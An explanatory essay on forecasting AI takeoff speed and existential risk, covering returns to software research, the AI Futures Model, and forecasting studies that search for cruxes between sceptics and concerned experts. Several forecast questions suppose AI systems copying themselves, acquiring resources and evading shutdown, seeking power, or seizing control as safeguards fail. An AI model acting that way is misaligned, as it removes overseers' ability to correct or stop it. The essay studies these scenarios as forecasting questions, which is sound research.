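### Returns to software research

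A narrower model leaves out chips and investment and covers only acceleration from better software. In this model, whether AI could keep accelerating depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research and each doubling of software efficiency also doubles how much research the AIs can do. Each new doubling requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before, because the easy ideas go first, but the AIs supply effort twice as fast. The length of each doubling relative to the last is therefore

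*b* = 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

If *r* = 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same time. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. At *r* = 2, for example, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last. At *r* = 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last, so progress fades. If *b* stayed below 1, the formula would imply infinitely many doublings in a finite time. That is impossible, so *r* must eventually fall as software approaches physical limits.

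Researchers can estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect the evidence on both rates. They assume that research effort, meaning staff and computing power together, has tripled each year. Published estimates of software progress vary widely, so the resulting values of *r* do too.

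| What the estimate of software progress covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied *r* | Length of each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training at the largest scales | 2.5 times | 0.83 | 15% longer than the last |
| Initial training | 3 times | 1.00 | Same as the last |
| All stages of development | 3.5 times | 1.14 | 8% shorter |
| All stages, a 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.10 | 30% shorter |

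The evidence therefore does not show whether *r* is above or below 1. It also comes from years when computing power was growing quickly, and a software-only takeoff would happen without that growth. If many algorithmic discoveries help only in larger training runs, as the estimate in the first row suggests, *r* could drop as soon as computing power stopped growing.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project included a loop of this kind in a model of the path from today's coding tools to superintelligence. The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace all of a leading company's programmers. In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and of selecting and interpreting experiments. This stage ends when an AI matches the best human researcher and can do all AI research. In the third stage, AI improves itself until it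 is superintelligent, meaning that at virtually all cognitive tasks it is twice as far ahead of the best humans as they are ahead of the median professional.

Coding soon stops limiting research speed, because faster programming cannot create more computing power for experiments. Takeoff speed then depends mainly on how quickly AI's research taste improves compared with how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even without more computing power.

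With Lifland's settings, each doubling would take about 20% longer than the one before in the median case, but doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations. In 17%, they shorten at least as sharply as in the model behind AI 2027, where each doubling took about 70% as long as the last. Computing power also grows in the new model, so takeoff can be quick even when taste alone would not sustain it. After allowing for things the model omits, such as automated chip production, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of the Automated Coder and a 60% chance that it does so within three years.

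How fast taste improves accounts for most of the difference between the new model and the old one. The AI Futures Project first estimated this rate indirectly, from how quickly AI had moved through the range of human ability on other measures. P-Zero Research, a new Australian organisation, has built a direct test that compares how well AIs and researchers judge which experiments will work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's August revision, reports that in preliminary results Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research questions with checkable answers. Lifland raised his estimate of the rate slightly, from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale. P-Zero Research had not published its results by then, so outsiders could not check them.

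The model makes one prediction about takeoff that people could test before takeoff begins. Doublings as aggressive as AI 2027's occur in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those where a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. In the model, an arrival that early therefore multiplies the odds of a very fast takeoff by about 2.6. Kokotajlo, who helped to build the model, is not sure the link is real. He thinks a late arrival could also bring an extremely fast takeoff, because huge amounts of computing power would have accumulated by then.

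Most of the later revisions concern timing. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. His median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

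In August the group gave most weight to a different measure, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. A simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The starting value is the weakest input. The method gives 45 months if current uplift is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, and 13 months if it is 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff. A good experiment measuring current uplift would narrow that range more than further argument about the model.

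Two of the August changes do concern takeoff. The model now includes the time companies need to retrain an AI before it can benefit from better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The forecasts also now assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so they allow for the deliberate slowdown that Anthropic's forecast left out.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he did not expect much evidence about takeoff speed in the following year. He thought disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than better parameter estimates.

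### Two curves that match for a year

Simple arithmetic shows why evidence about speed comes late. Suppose that AI capability, on some scale, doubles every four months. On a rival view the first doubling also takes four months, but each one after that takes 10% less time than the last. The first *n* doublings on the rival view take

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 40(1 − 0.9^*n*) months.

Setting this equal to 12 gives *n* = 3.4, and setting it equal to 24 gives *n* = 8.7.

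| Months from the start | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.8-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 12 | 8-fold | 10-fold |
| 18 | 23-fold | 51-fold |
| 24 | 64-fold | 415-fold |
| 36 | 512-fold | 3.8 million-fold |

After a year the accelerating curve is only 1.3 times as high as the steady one. Errors in measured time horizons are large. If a measurement is typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, one measurement after 12 months gives a typical likelihood ratio of 1.08, which barely distinguishes the two curves. One measurement after 24 months gives a typical ratio of about 38.

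Even this assumes both sides agreed on the initial doubling time. Someone who sees 10-fold growth in the first year can instead conclude that doublings are steady and take 3.5 months. They would then expect 109-fold growth after two years, which is much closer to 415-fold than the original 64-fold was. Someone who believes in steady growth can keep that belief for a long time by adjusting the rate after every surprise.

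The 10% figure comes from the timelines model that accompanied AI 2027, which applied it to time horizons in its faster-than-exponential case. The blogger Titotal criticized the model in 2025, partly because the curve reaches infinity on a date that hardly depends on how capable AI is now. This follows from the formula. If the first doubling takes four months, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months from any starting point. A target ten doublings away takes 26 months to reach, and one twenty doublings away takes 35. Making today's AI a thousand times weaker therefore delays the target by only nine months, whereas with steady doublings it would delay it by 40. Titotal also argued that the curve fitted past data poorly and that the reasons for choosing it were weak.

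The AI Futures Project's main reason is that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. The time horizon must then become infinite on some finite date, which can't happen under steady exponential growth. This is a reasonable argument for expecting some acceleration in that measure, but it doesn't support choosing 10% over 3% or 20%. An infinite horizon also doesn't imply infinite ability, since an AI could beat people at tasks of any length and still improve at an ordinary pace. Still, the choice greatly affects the forecast dates. In Kokotajlo's December 2025 forecast, switching to steady doublings delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Steady doublings at the faster recent rate of about four months gave 2030.

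This ambiguity has already appeared in real data. METR's time horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before, which could be the start of an accelerating curve. Kokotajlo doubted this, because other benchmarks sped up too and theory gives no reason to expect them to follow the same curve. He thought it more likely that companies had made a one-off gain by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards for success. If so, growth should slow as reinforcement learning takes up most of the training budget, and he thought a slowdown within a year or two more likely than not. Three months later the fast trend had continued, which is slight evidence against a slowdown, but a steady four-month doubling time would also predict it.

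### Whether the loop sustains itself now

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop directly instead of fitting curves. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration and distinguish it from full automation of research. Progress could slow down even with AI doing all the work of human researchers, if finding new ideas became harder quickly enough.

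Their method treats AI development as a chain of causes and gives each link an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives its strength. After some rearrangement, progress accelerates by itself if

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of software efficiency on capability) > 1.

The return to research is the same ratio as *r* above, and they set it to 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Based on past models, the third term is about 6.5, which means a tenfold gain in effective compute adds about 15 points to the ECI. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point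 more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on whether the loop sustains itself, so they make a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any speed-up from AI. Anthropic's staff have since reported working about four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. That is below the threshold, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop probably does not yet sustain itself.

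The staff's figure is very likely too high, and programming is only part of research, so the true gain may be well below 9% a point. If the speed-up were twofold, the gain would be about 4% a point. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts current growth in the ECI at 15 points a year. At that pace, a gain of 15% a point would raise research productivity about eightfold every year, which companies could hardly miss in their own records.

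The conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues use the estimate that software efficiency triples each year, which covers only initial training and dates from 2024. With the tenfold estimate they also cite, the return would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, so the same 9% would be enough. The threefold estimate may still be the better choice, because research effort now seems to be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding AIs had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort lowers the return and raises the threshold. For now, the calculation is more useful for identifying which numbers matter than for judging whether AI has passed the threshold.

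Even a loop that passed the threshold might not produce a takeoff. Suppose training an AI involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress on that process could be rapid, but even eliminating its use of computing power would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, since AI is likely to help most where researchers can check results easily. AI could also improve rapidly at optimising algorithms but much more slowly at the broader skills that the economy needs. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this without giving up their view. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the money that better AI earns, which pays for more chips and data and could sustain an acceleration that software alone could not.

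AI companies could supply much of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their software efficiency is growing and how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. The ideal experiment would give teams random amounts of labour and computing power, but it would be expensive. A much cheaper substitute is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the staff alone would achieve little, a sudden supply of AI researchers would probably achieve less than a fast-takeoff model assumes.

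## Finding questions that separate rival views

Cunningham and colleagues' survey of research managers would be cheap, but it would be useful only if its answers would change somebody's beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and use forecasts, has developed measures of how much an answer would change a belief. It tried them on the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, a forecast nobody can check for decades. FRI looks for cruxes, which are earlier events whose outcomes would change someone's probability of the catastrophe.

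### Value of information

Suppose a forecaster gives a distant event, *U*, a probability of 10%. She gives a crux, *c*, a probability of 20%, and would raise *U* to 30% if *c* happened. Her present forecast has to equal the weighted average of her possible later ones, because otherwise she would already expect to change her mind in a known direction. So

0.10 = 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × P(*U* | not *c*),

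which makes P(*U* | not *c*) 5%. The answer will either triple her forecast or halve it.

Two quantities from information theory turn this into a score. Entropy measures how uncertain she is now. For a yes-or-no event with probability *p*, it is

H(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*),

which is the penalty she expects under the logarithmic scoring rule when she reports what she believes. It is 0 if she is certain, 0.325 at 10%, and 0.693, its highest value, at 50%. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a belief moves. For a move from *p* to *q*, it is

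KL(*q*‖*p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

This is how much she would expect her logarithmic score to improve if she replaced the old forecast with the new one and the new one is right. The expected improvement is 0.1537 for a move from 10% to 30% and 0.0167 for a move from 10% to 5%.

Value of information (VOI) is the average size of the move, weighted by the chance of each answer:

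VOI = P(*c*) · KL(P(*U*|*c*)‖P(*U*)) + P(not *c*) · KL(P(*U*|not *c*)‖P(*U*)).

Here the question is worth 0.2 × 0.1537 + 0.8 × 0.0167 = 0.0441. The best possible question would be *U* itself, because its answer would remove all her uncertainty. That would be worth 0.325, so this question achieves 0.0441 / 0.325 = 13.6% of the maximum.

Few real questions come close to the maximum value a question could have for a forecaster. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will raise her forecast to 28%, and if not, she will lower it to 15.7%. This question has only 2.1% of the maximum value for her, even though it sounds important.

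Because VOI weights each change of mind by its probability, a question about a shocking event can score close to zero if the event is unlikely. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the typical sceptic would have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1.3% if AIs killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. But that sceptic gave those events a probability of only 0.25%, so the question scored about 0.01% of the maximum VOI. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags. They matter to anyone watching for danger, but a forecaster who wants to learn something by 2030 should focus on other questions.

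### Value of discrimination

The answer to a question can change two people's forecasts without bringing them closer together. Value of discrimination (VOD) is the expected reduction in their disagreement from learning the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement by how much each person would expect to gain in logarithmic score by adopting the other's forecast, if the other were right. For forecasts *p* and *q*, the two gains add up to KL(*p*‖*q*) + KL(*q*‖*p*). VOD is this sum today minus its expected value after the answer is known. If the two people disagree about how likely each answer is, the calculation uses the geometric mean of their odds.

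Suppose Alice now puts extinction from AI at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but Alice gives the transformation a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Learning whether the transformation happened would remove 99.3% of their disagreement, because they disagree almost entirely about economic growth. A negative VOD means that learning the answer to a question should move two people's forecasts further apart.

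### Interviewing experts for cruxes

Most forecasting questions about AI come from platforms where people write about whatever interests them. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether interviews would produce more informative questions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. Each participant gave a probability that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. Participants then named events that would shift that probability substantially and that they thought at least 10% likely, sometimes assuming an earlier event had already happened. Linking these events produces the tree.

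McCaslin and colleagues turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution rules. Eight superforecasters estimated the probability of each event and said how their forecast of extinction would change if it did or did not happen. The researchers then compared 13 of the new questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative (*p* = .025, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about one in 40 such studies). Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

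| Question | Origin | Average share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away basic freedoms from many people in a country, by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, by 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable a costly AI that seeks power, by 2050 | Interviews | 1.59% |
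| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible, by 2030 | Interviews | 1.37% |
| Success of "superalignment" | Platform | 0.28% |
| The Turing test bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor | Platform | 0.27% |

The question about freedoms shows how much work it takes to make a vague fear resolvable. It resolves "yes" if AI systems do any of five things in some country, such as freezing assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year, or preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

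The ninefold result was measured against an easy baseline, because platforms choose questions that people want to forecast and do not try to maximise VOI. The scores are also averages over only eight people, so one unusual rater can dominate them. If seven raters thought a question worthless and the eighth thought it worth 50% of the maximum, the average would be 6.25%, nearly the top score in the table. The raters also had to judge tiny probabilities quickly, over horizons of decades. They could say only how they expected to change their minds, and McCaslin and colleagues want to check in 2030 whether forecasters revise their views as they predicted.

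Even so, a larger share of the interview questions concerned harm from AI (20%, against 7% of the platform questions) and alignment (20% against 12%). The superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harms, whereas the experts preferred questions about advanced capabilities and whether anyone had aligned an AI. McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether forecasting skill, professional training or prior worry explained this difference, because all their experts were highly concerned about AI and all their superforecasters were relatively sceptical.

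### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought such groups together in an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. Four months of discussion in a 2022 tournament had moved neither side much (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested many of them. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

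The strict definition of existential catastrophe covered extinction, or a collapse beginning before 2100 in which either the population stayed below 1 million or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Rosenberg and colleagues chose sceptics who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% and concerned participants whom they expected to put the probability of catastrophe above 10%. The size of the gap between the groups therefore partly reflects how they were chosen and does not show how divided experts are in general.

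Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read and argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, they also met one member of the other side by video to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The project considered about 250 ideas. Participants gave ten-minute forecasts on 33 of the resulting questions and spent about an hour on each of four more, some of which were fuller versions of the first 33.

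| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The medians moved slightly closer together, though the sceptics' mean fell while their median rose. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited how governments and the public reacted to AI that spring, soon after the release of GPT-4. Only one clearly credited something like an argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. The project may therefore have produced even less agreement than the change in the medians indicates.

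Rosenberg and colleagues considered four hypotheses about why the groups disagreed: that participants had not engaged with each other's arguments, that they expected different things by 2030, that they expected different things in the longer run, or that they differed over matters much broader than AI.

Lack of engagement looks like a poor explanation of the disagreement. At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and these lists mostly matched the other side's own. The concerned group knew that the sceptics thought it very hard to kill everyone, and the sceptics knew that the concerned group thought alignment a hard technical problem. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's list left out its first claim, that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' own first argument was the opposite,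 that extinction requires many things to go wrong. People who treat one of these outcomes as the default will ask for a detailed story about the other. The sceptics could repeat most of the case for concern without having taken in the concerned group's starting point.

Adversarial collaborations seldom end with one side giving in, even when the participants can run experiments. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars from 13 such projects, most of them in psychology and economics. About 34% said someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. All the projects had finished or nearly finished, so this sample probably makes the method look more successful than it is. The AI participants had no experiment to run, so it would have been surprising if they had converged.

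### What the groups expected by 2030

The hypothesis about near-term expectations matters most for testing. If it were right, the groups would disagree about what happens by 2030 but agree about what each outcome would mean, as Alice and Bob do. The table gives each group's median answers to six of the questions. The medians come from different people, so they need not be as consistent with each other as one person's answers would be.

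| Event by 2030 | Chance: sceptics | Chance: concerned | Sceptics' risk if yes / if no | Concerned group's risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% / 0.1% | 25% / 22.8% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 6% / 32.4% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% / 0.02% | 28% / 16.7% |
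| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 40% / 18.9% |
| The US government requires testing before deployment | 10% | 80% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 21% / 21% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 10% | 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 25% / 25% |

The groups disagreed widely about what would happen over the next seven years, and even more about what those events would imply for the risk. If METR found the dangerous abilities in the first row, the median sceptic would raise their risk estimate tenfold, to only 1%, while the median concerned participant's estimate would be 25%.

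The question about 4% growth had no informational value for the median member of either group. Many participants saw no clear link to catastrophe, and some pointed out that the US economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s. A growth question can therefore separate views about takeoff speed, as it does for Christiano and Yudkowsky, while providing very little information about risk. A stronger version was whether growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070. This was the most informative question for the concerned group, at 8.9% of the maximum, but it would have widened the gap between the groups. One concerned participant said that surviving such a year would be reassuring, because AGI would then probably exist without having killed everyone.

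Among questions resolving by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The question about superforecasters scored highest for sceptics, at 1.15% of the maximum. The question about alignment researchers scored highest for the concerned group, at 2.43%, but was worth nothing to the median sceptic. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated a change in their peers' views as a sign that important new evidence had appeared, and less as a reason to conform. Either way, these questions are poor tests of rival theories, because they don't specify what the new evidence would be and because superforecasters who all waited for each other to change their minds would never do so.

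### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

The question about METR was most often the best convergent crux, meaning the question that would do most to bring a pair's forecasts together. Counting its quick and careful versions together, it ranked first for 49 of the 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, while the next best question ranked first for only seven. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the pair in the middle of the ranking, called Blake and Yael. Blake puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael puts it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. Blake gives the METR finding a 15% chance and Yael gives it 31.5%, for a combined probability of 22.2%.

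If METR finds the abilities, Yael's forecast will rise to 30.5% and Blake's to 0.22%, so the gap will widen to about 30 points. If it does not, Yael's will fall to 19.4% and the gap will narrow to about 19 points. Rosenberg and colleagues put the expected gap at 21.48 points, which is 5.35% smaller than today's on the logarithmic measure of disagreement. Weighting the two gaps in percentage points instead gives 21.7, which is about one point, or 4.6%, smaller than today's. Either way, about 95% of the disagreement would remain.

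Blake and Yael would both move in the same direction rather than meet in the middle, which is what people usually hope a crux will produce. The expected gap between their views shrinks because the likelier answer is "no", which would make Yael less worried.

In its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that arithmetic may be partly to blame. If people disagree a lot, it argues, a single question probably cannot be expected to reconcile them, since otherwise they would already disagree less. Part of this is right. Nobody can expect their own forecast to move in a particular direction on average, so each person can expect the gap to close only if they expect the other to move. The amount by which Blake expects Yael's forecast to move is

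(Blake's P(*c*) − Yael's P(*c*)) × (Yael's P(*U*|*c*) − Yael's P(*U*|not *c*)).

This is (0.15 − 0.315) × (30.5 − 19.4), or a fall of 1.8 points. Yael expects Blake's forecast to hardly move, because it barely depends on the answer. Yael's own probabilities imply that the gap will stay at 22.7 points.

The formula also shows where the argument goes too far. If two people agree on how likely the crux is, the first bracket is zero and neither can expect the other to come closer. But Alice and Bob disagree about their crux by 43 points, and both are sure that the answer will bring them together. Two people can reconcile completely only if their probabilities for the crux differ by at least as much as their probabilities for catastrophe. With medians of 0.1% and 25%, they must differ by about 25 points. The groups were 24 points apart on the METR question and 70 points apart on mandatory testing.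 A much better crux was therefore mathematically possible, and the limit was the second bracket, since going by the medians, the METR finding would move the concerned group by only about two points.

The sceptics' low starting point limits how much they can expect to learn. To be consistent, someone whose forecast is 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to later raising it above 1%. If the groups converge in a way the sceptics expect, nearly all the change will have to come from the concerned group.

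### Poor questions and overlapping ones

Better questions might have been more useful, and some of these were plainly flawed. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems with very different goals would all seek resources and self-preservation, yet a question requiring four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this was worth nothing to the median member of either group. One participant said that it would be easy to demonstrate. Another said that the forecast depended so heavily on who was judging that it was essentially meaningless. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary complained that one of the criteria in the study's appendix was much harder than the others and would take a team of human engineers.

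The measurements were also noisy. Participants answered the METR question twice, with very slightly different wording. The concerned group's median probability was 40% in the ten-minute version and 25% in the one-hour version, and the sceptics' risk estimate after a positive finding was 0.25% in the first and 1% in the second. On the question about escalating AI disasters, the concerned group's median risk estimate if the disasters happened was 37% in the quick version and 17% in the careful one. Their starting forecast was 25%, so the same event raised their estimate in one version and lowered it in the other.

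Noise of this kind can make the best question look better than it is, because picking each person's highest of 37 noisy scores favours scores that are too high by chance. When Rosenberg and colleagues took each person's single most informative question, the median was worth 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among sceptics. The *Conditional Trees* interviews, which used a different method to find cruxes, provide a rough check. Their best question resolving by 2030 was worth 3.55%. Neither of these large searches found a question resolving by 2030 that the typical rater thought worth even a tenth of the maximum. Poor wording probably explains some of this weakness but is unlikely to explain most of it.

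The cruxes might also be much more informative together than separately. Participants never said how they would react to several events at once. Suppose catastrophe happens exactly when AI becomes able to seize power and safeguards fail, and that these two events are independent, each with a probability of 50%. The risk is then 25%. Learning about either event alone is worth 38% of the maximum, but learning about both is worth 100%, more than the sum of the two separate values. The questions could also overlap. If METR finds that AI can evade shutdown, AI is more likely to be able to write and deploy other AI too, so the second answer would add little to the first.

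Overlap seems to be the larger effect here. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants considered everything an event would imply about the world in 2030, beyond its direct effect on risk. Someone who imagined the METR finding would then already have imagined many of the events that usually go with it, so adding the separate values would count the same evidence several times. A future study could settle this fairly easily by asking for forecasts under three or four complete scenarios for 2030 instead of 37 separate events.

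Participants within each group also disagreed, which the median pair does not show. Some concerned participants would be more worried by the METR finding because it would mean that dangerous AI was arriving sooner. Others would be less worried because testers would have caught the problem in time. The finding would bring a sceptic who became more alarmed closer to a concerned participant who was reassured, but it would move other pairs apart.

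### Agreement about the next thousand years

The groups disagreed much less about the very long run. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least one of three bad outcomes would happen in the next 1,000 years: extinction caused by AI, a 50% fall in population because of misaligned AI, or average human well-being below 4 out of 10 because of misalignment, accidents or misuse. The median probability was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among sceptics. The concerned group put most of this risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly over the millennium.

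The groups seem to disagree about the shape of the risk rather than its total, and uneventful years do least to resolve that kind of disagreement. However, the two totals may cover different outcomes. Low well-being is very different from extinction, and a group could reach 30% mainly through one or the other. The strict original definition also does not explain all of the disagreement before 2100. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period this century, the median was 1% among the sceptics and 32% in the other group. Allowing for survivors in remote places raised the sceptics' figure tenfold but still left the groups far apart.

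The two groups also largely agreed about whether powerful AI would arrive this century. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median year by which the concerned group expected this was 2045, while the sceptics' median was 2450.

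The sceptics expected more than three centuries to pass between AI outperforming people at most cognitive work and AI running the world. Some of them argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that a long tail of tasks would still require humans. This implies a far slower takeoff than any in the models of Davidson or the AI Futures Project. It also suggests a kind of crux that the study mostly lacked, about how quickly AI would gain control of factories, armies and infrastructure once it could do the thinking. Nearly all the questions had to resolve by 2030, and the sceptics expected little of this shift in control to have started by then. These distant dates deserve little trust, because most of what researchers know about forecasting accuracy comes from questions that resolve within two years, and several participants described their long-range numbers as very rough.

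### Worldviews and track records

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the arguments often rested on assumptions about more than AI. Sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, whereas sceptics wanted to see real AIs doing dangerous things.

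Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned whether this is a worldview at all. One objected that the concerned group might trust long arguments only when the subject is AI, which would look more like special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory to explain it, while a sceptic can point to the record. A third did not accept this as an excuse, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that the concerned group's argument is wrong too. The first objection could be tested by having the same two groups argue about some other technology. If the same people again favoured theory, the worldview explanation would gain support.

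*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI debates in Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the contested premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Forecasting questions work best for the factual premises. A causal premise, such as the claim that greater intelligence reliably leads to control, affects how someone interprets every forecast, and no single result by 2030 would refute it.

An onlooker may still learn more from these questions than the participants expect to. The participants judge a question by how far its answer would change their view of catastrophe, but an onlooker can also compare how well they predicted the answer. If we treat the medians as the forecasts of two people, a positive METR finding by 2030 would favour the concerned forecaster by 25 to 1, and its absence would favour the sceptic by 1.3 to 1. Mandatory testing has no value as a crux for either median,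 but it separates their records more evenly. A US government testing requirement by 2030 would favour the concerned forecaster by 8 to 1, and the lack of one would favour the sceptic by 4.5 to 1.

Such a record would be some evidence of which group understands AI and the politics around it. It would be evidence about the risk in 2100 only if the same judgment produced both sets of forecasts. The two groups' reactions to the METR question suggest that the link between the two sets is weak, since a sceptic who lost that bet at 25 to 1 would still typically put the chance of catastrophe at 1%.

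## What tournaments and expert panels reveal

If good near-term forecasters also held distinctive views about the risk in 2100, outsiders would have a reason to favour those views long before then. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such a link in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Over four stages, they made forecasts, wrote their reasons and refined both in teams, with prizes for good reasoning. For questions about years after 2030, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts.

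Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the median answers on AI from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
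| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. The experts' medians imply an annual hazard that falls from about 0.054% between 2030 and 2050 to 0.039% after 2050, while the superforecasters' medians imply one that rises nearly fivefold, from 0.0015% to 0.007%. These figures are rough because the median for each date may come from a different person.

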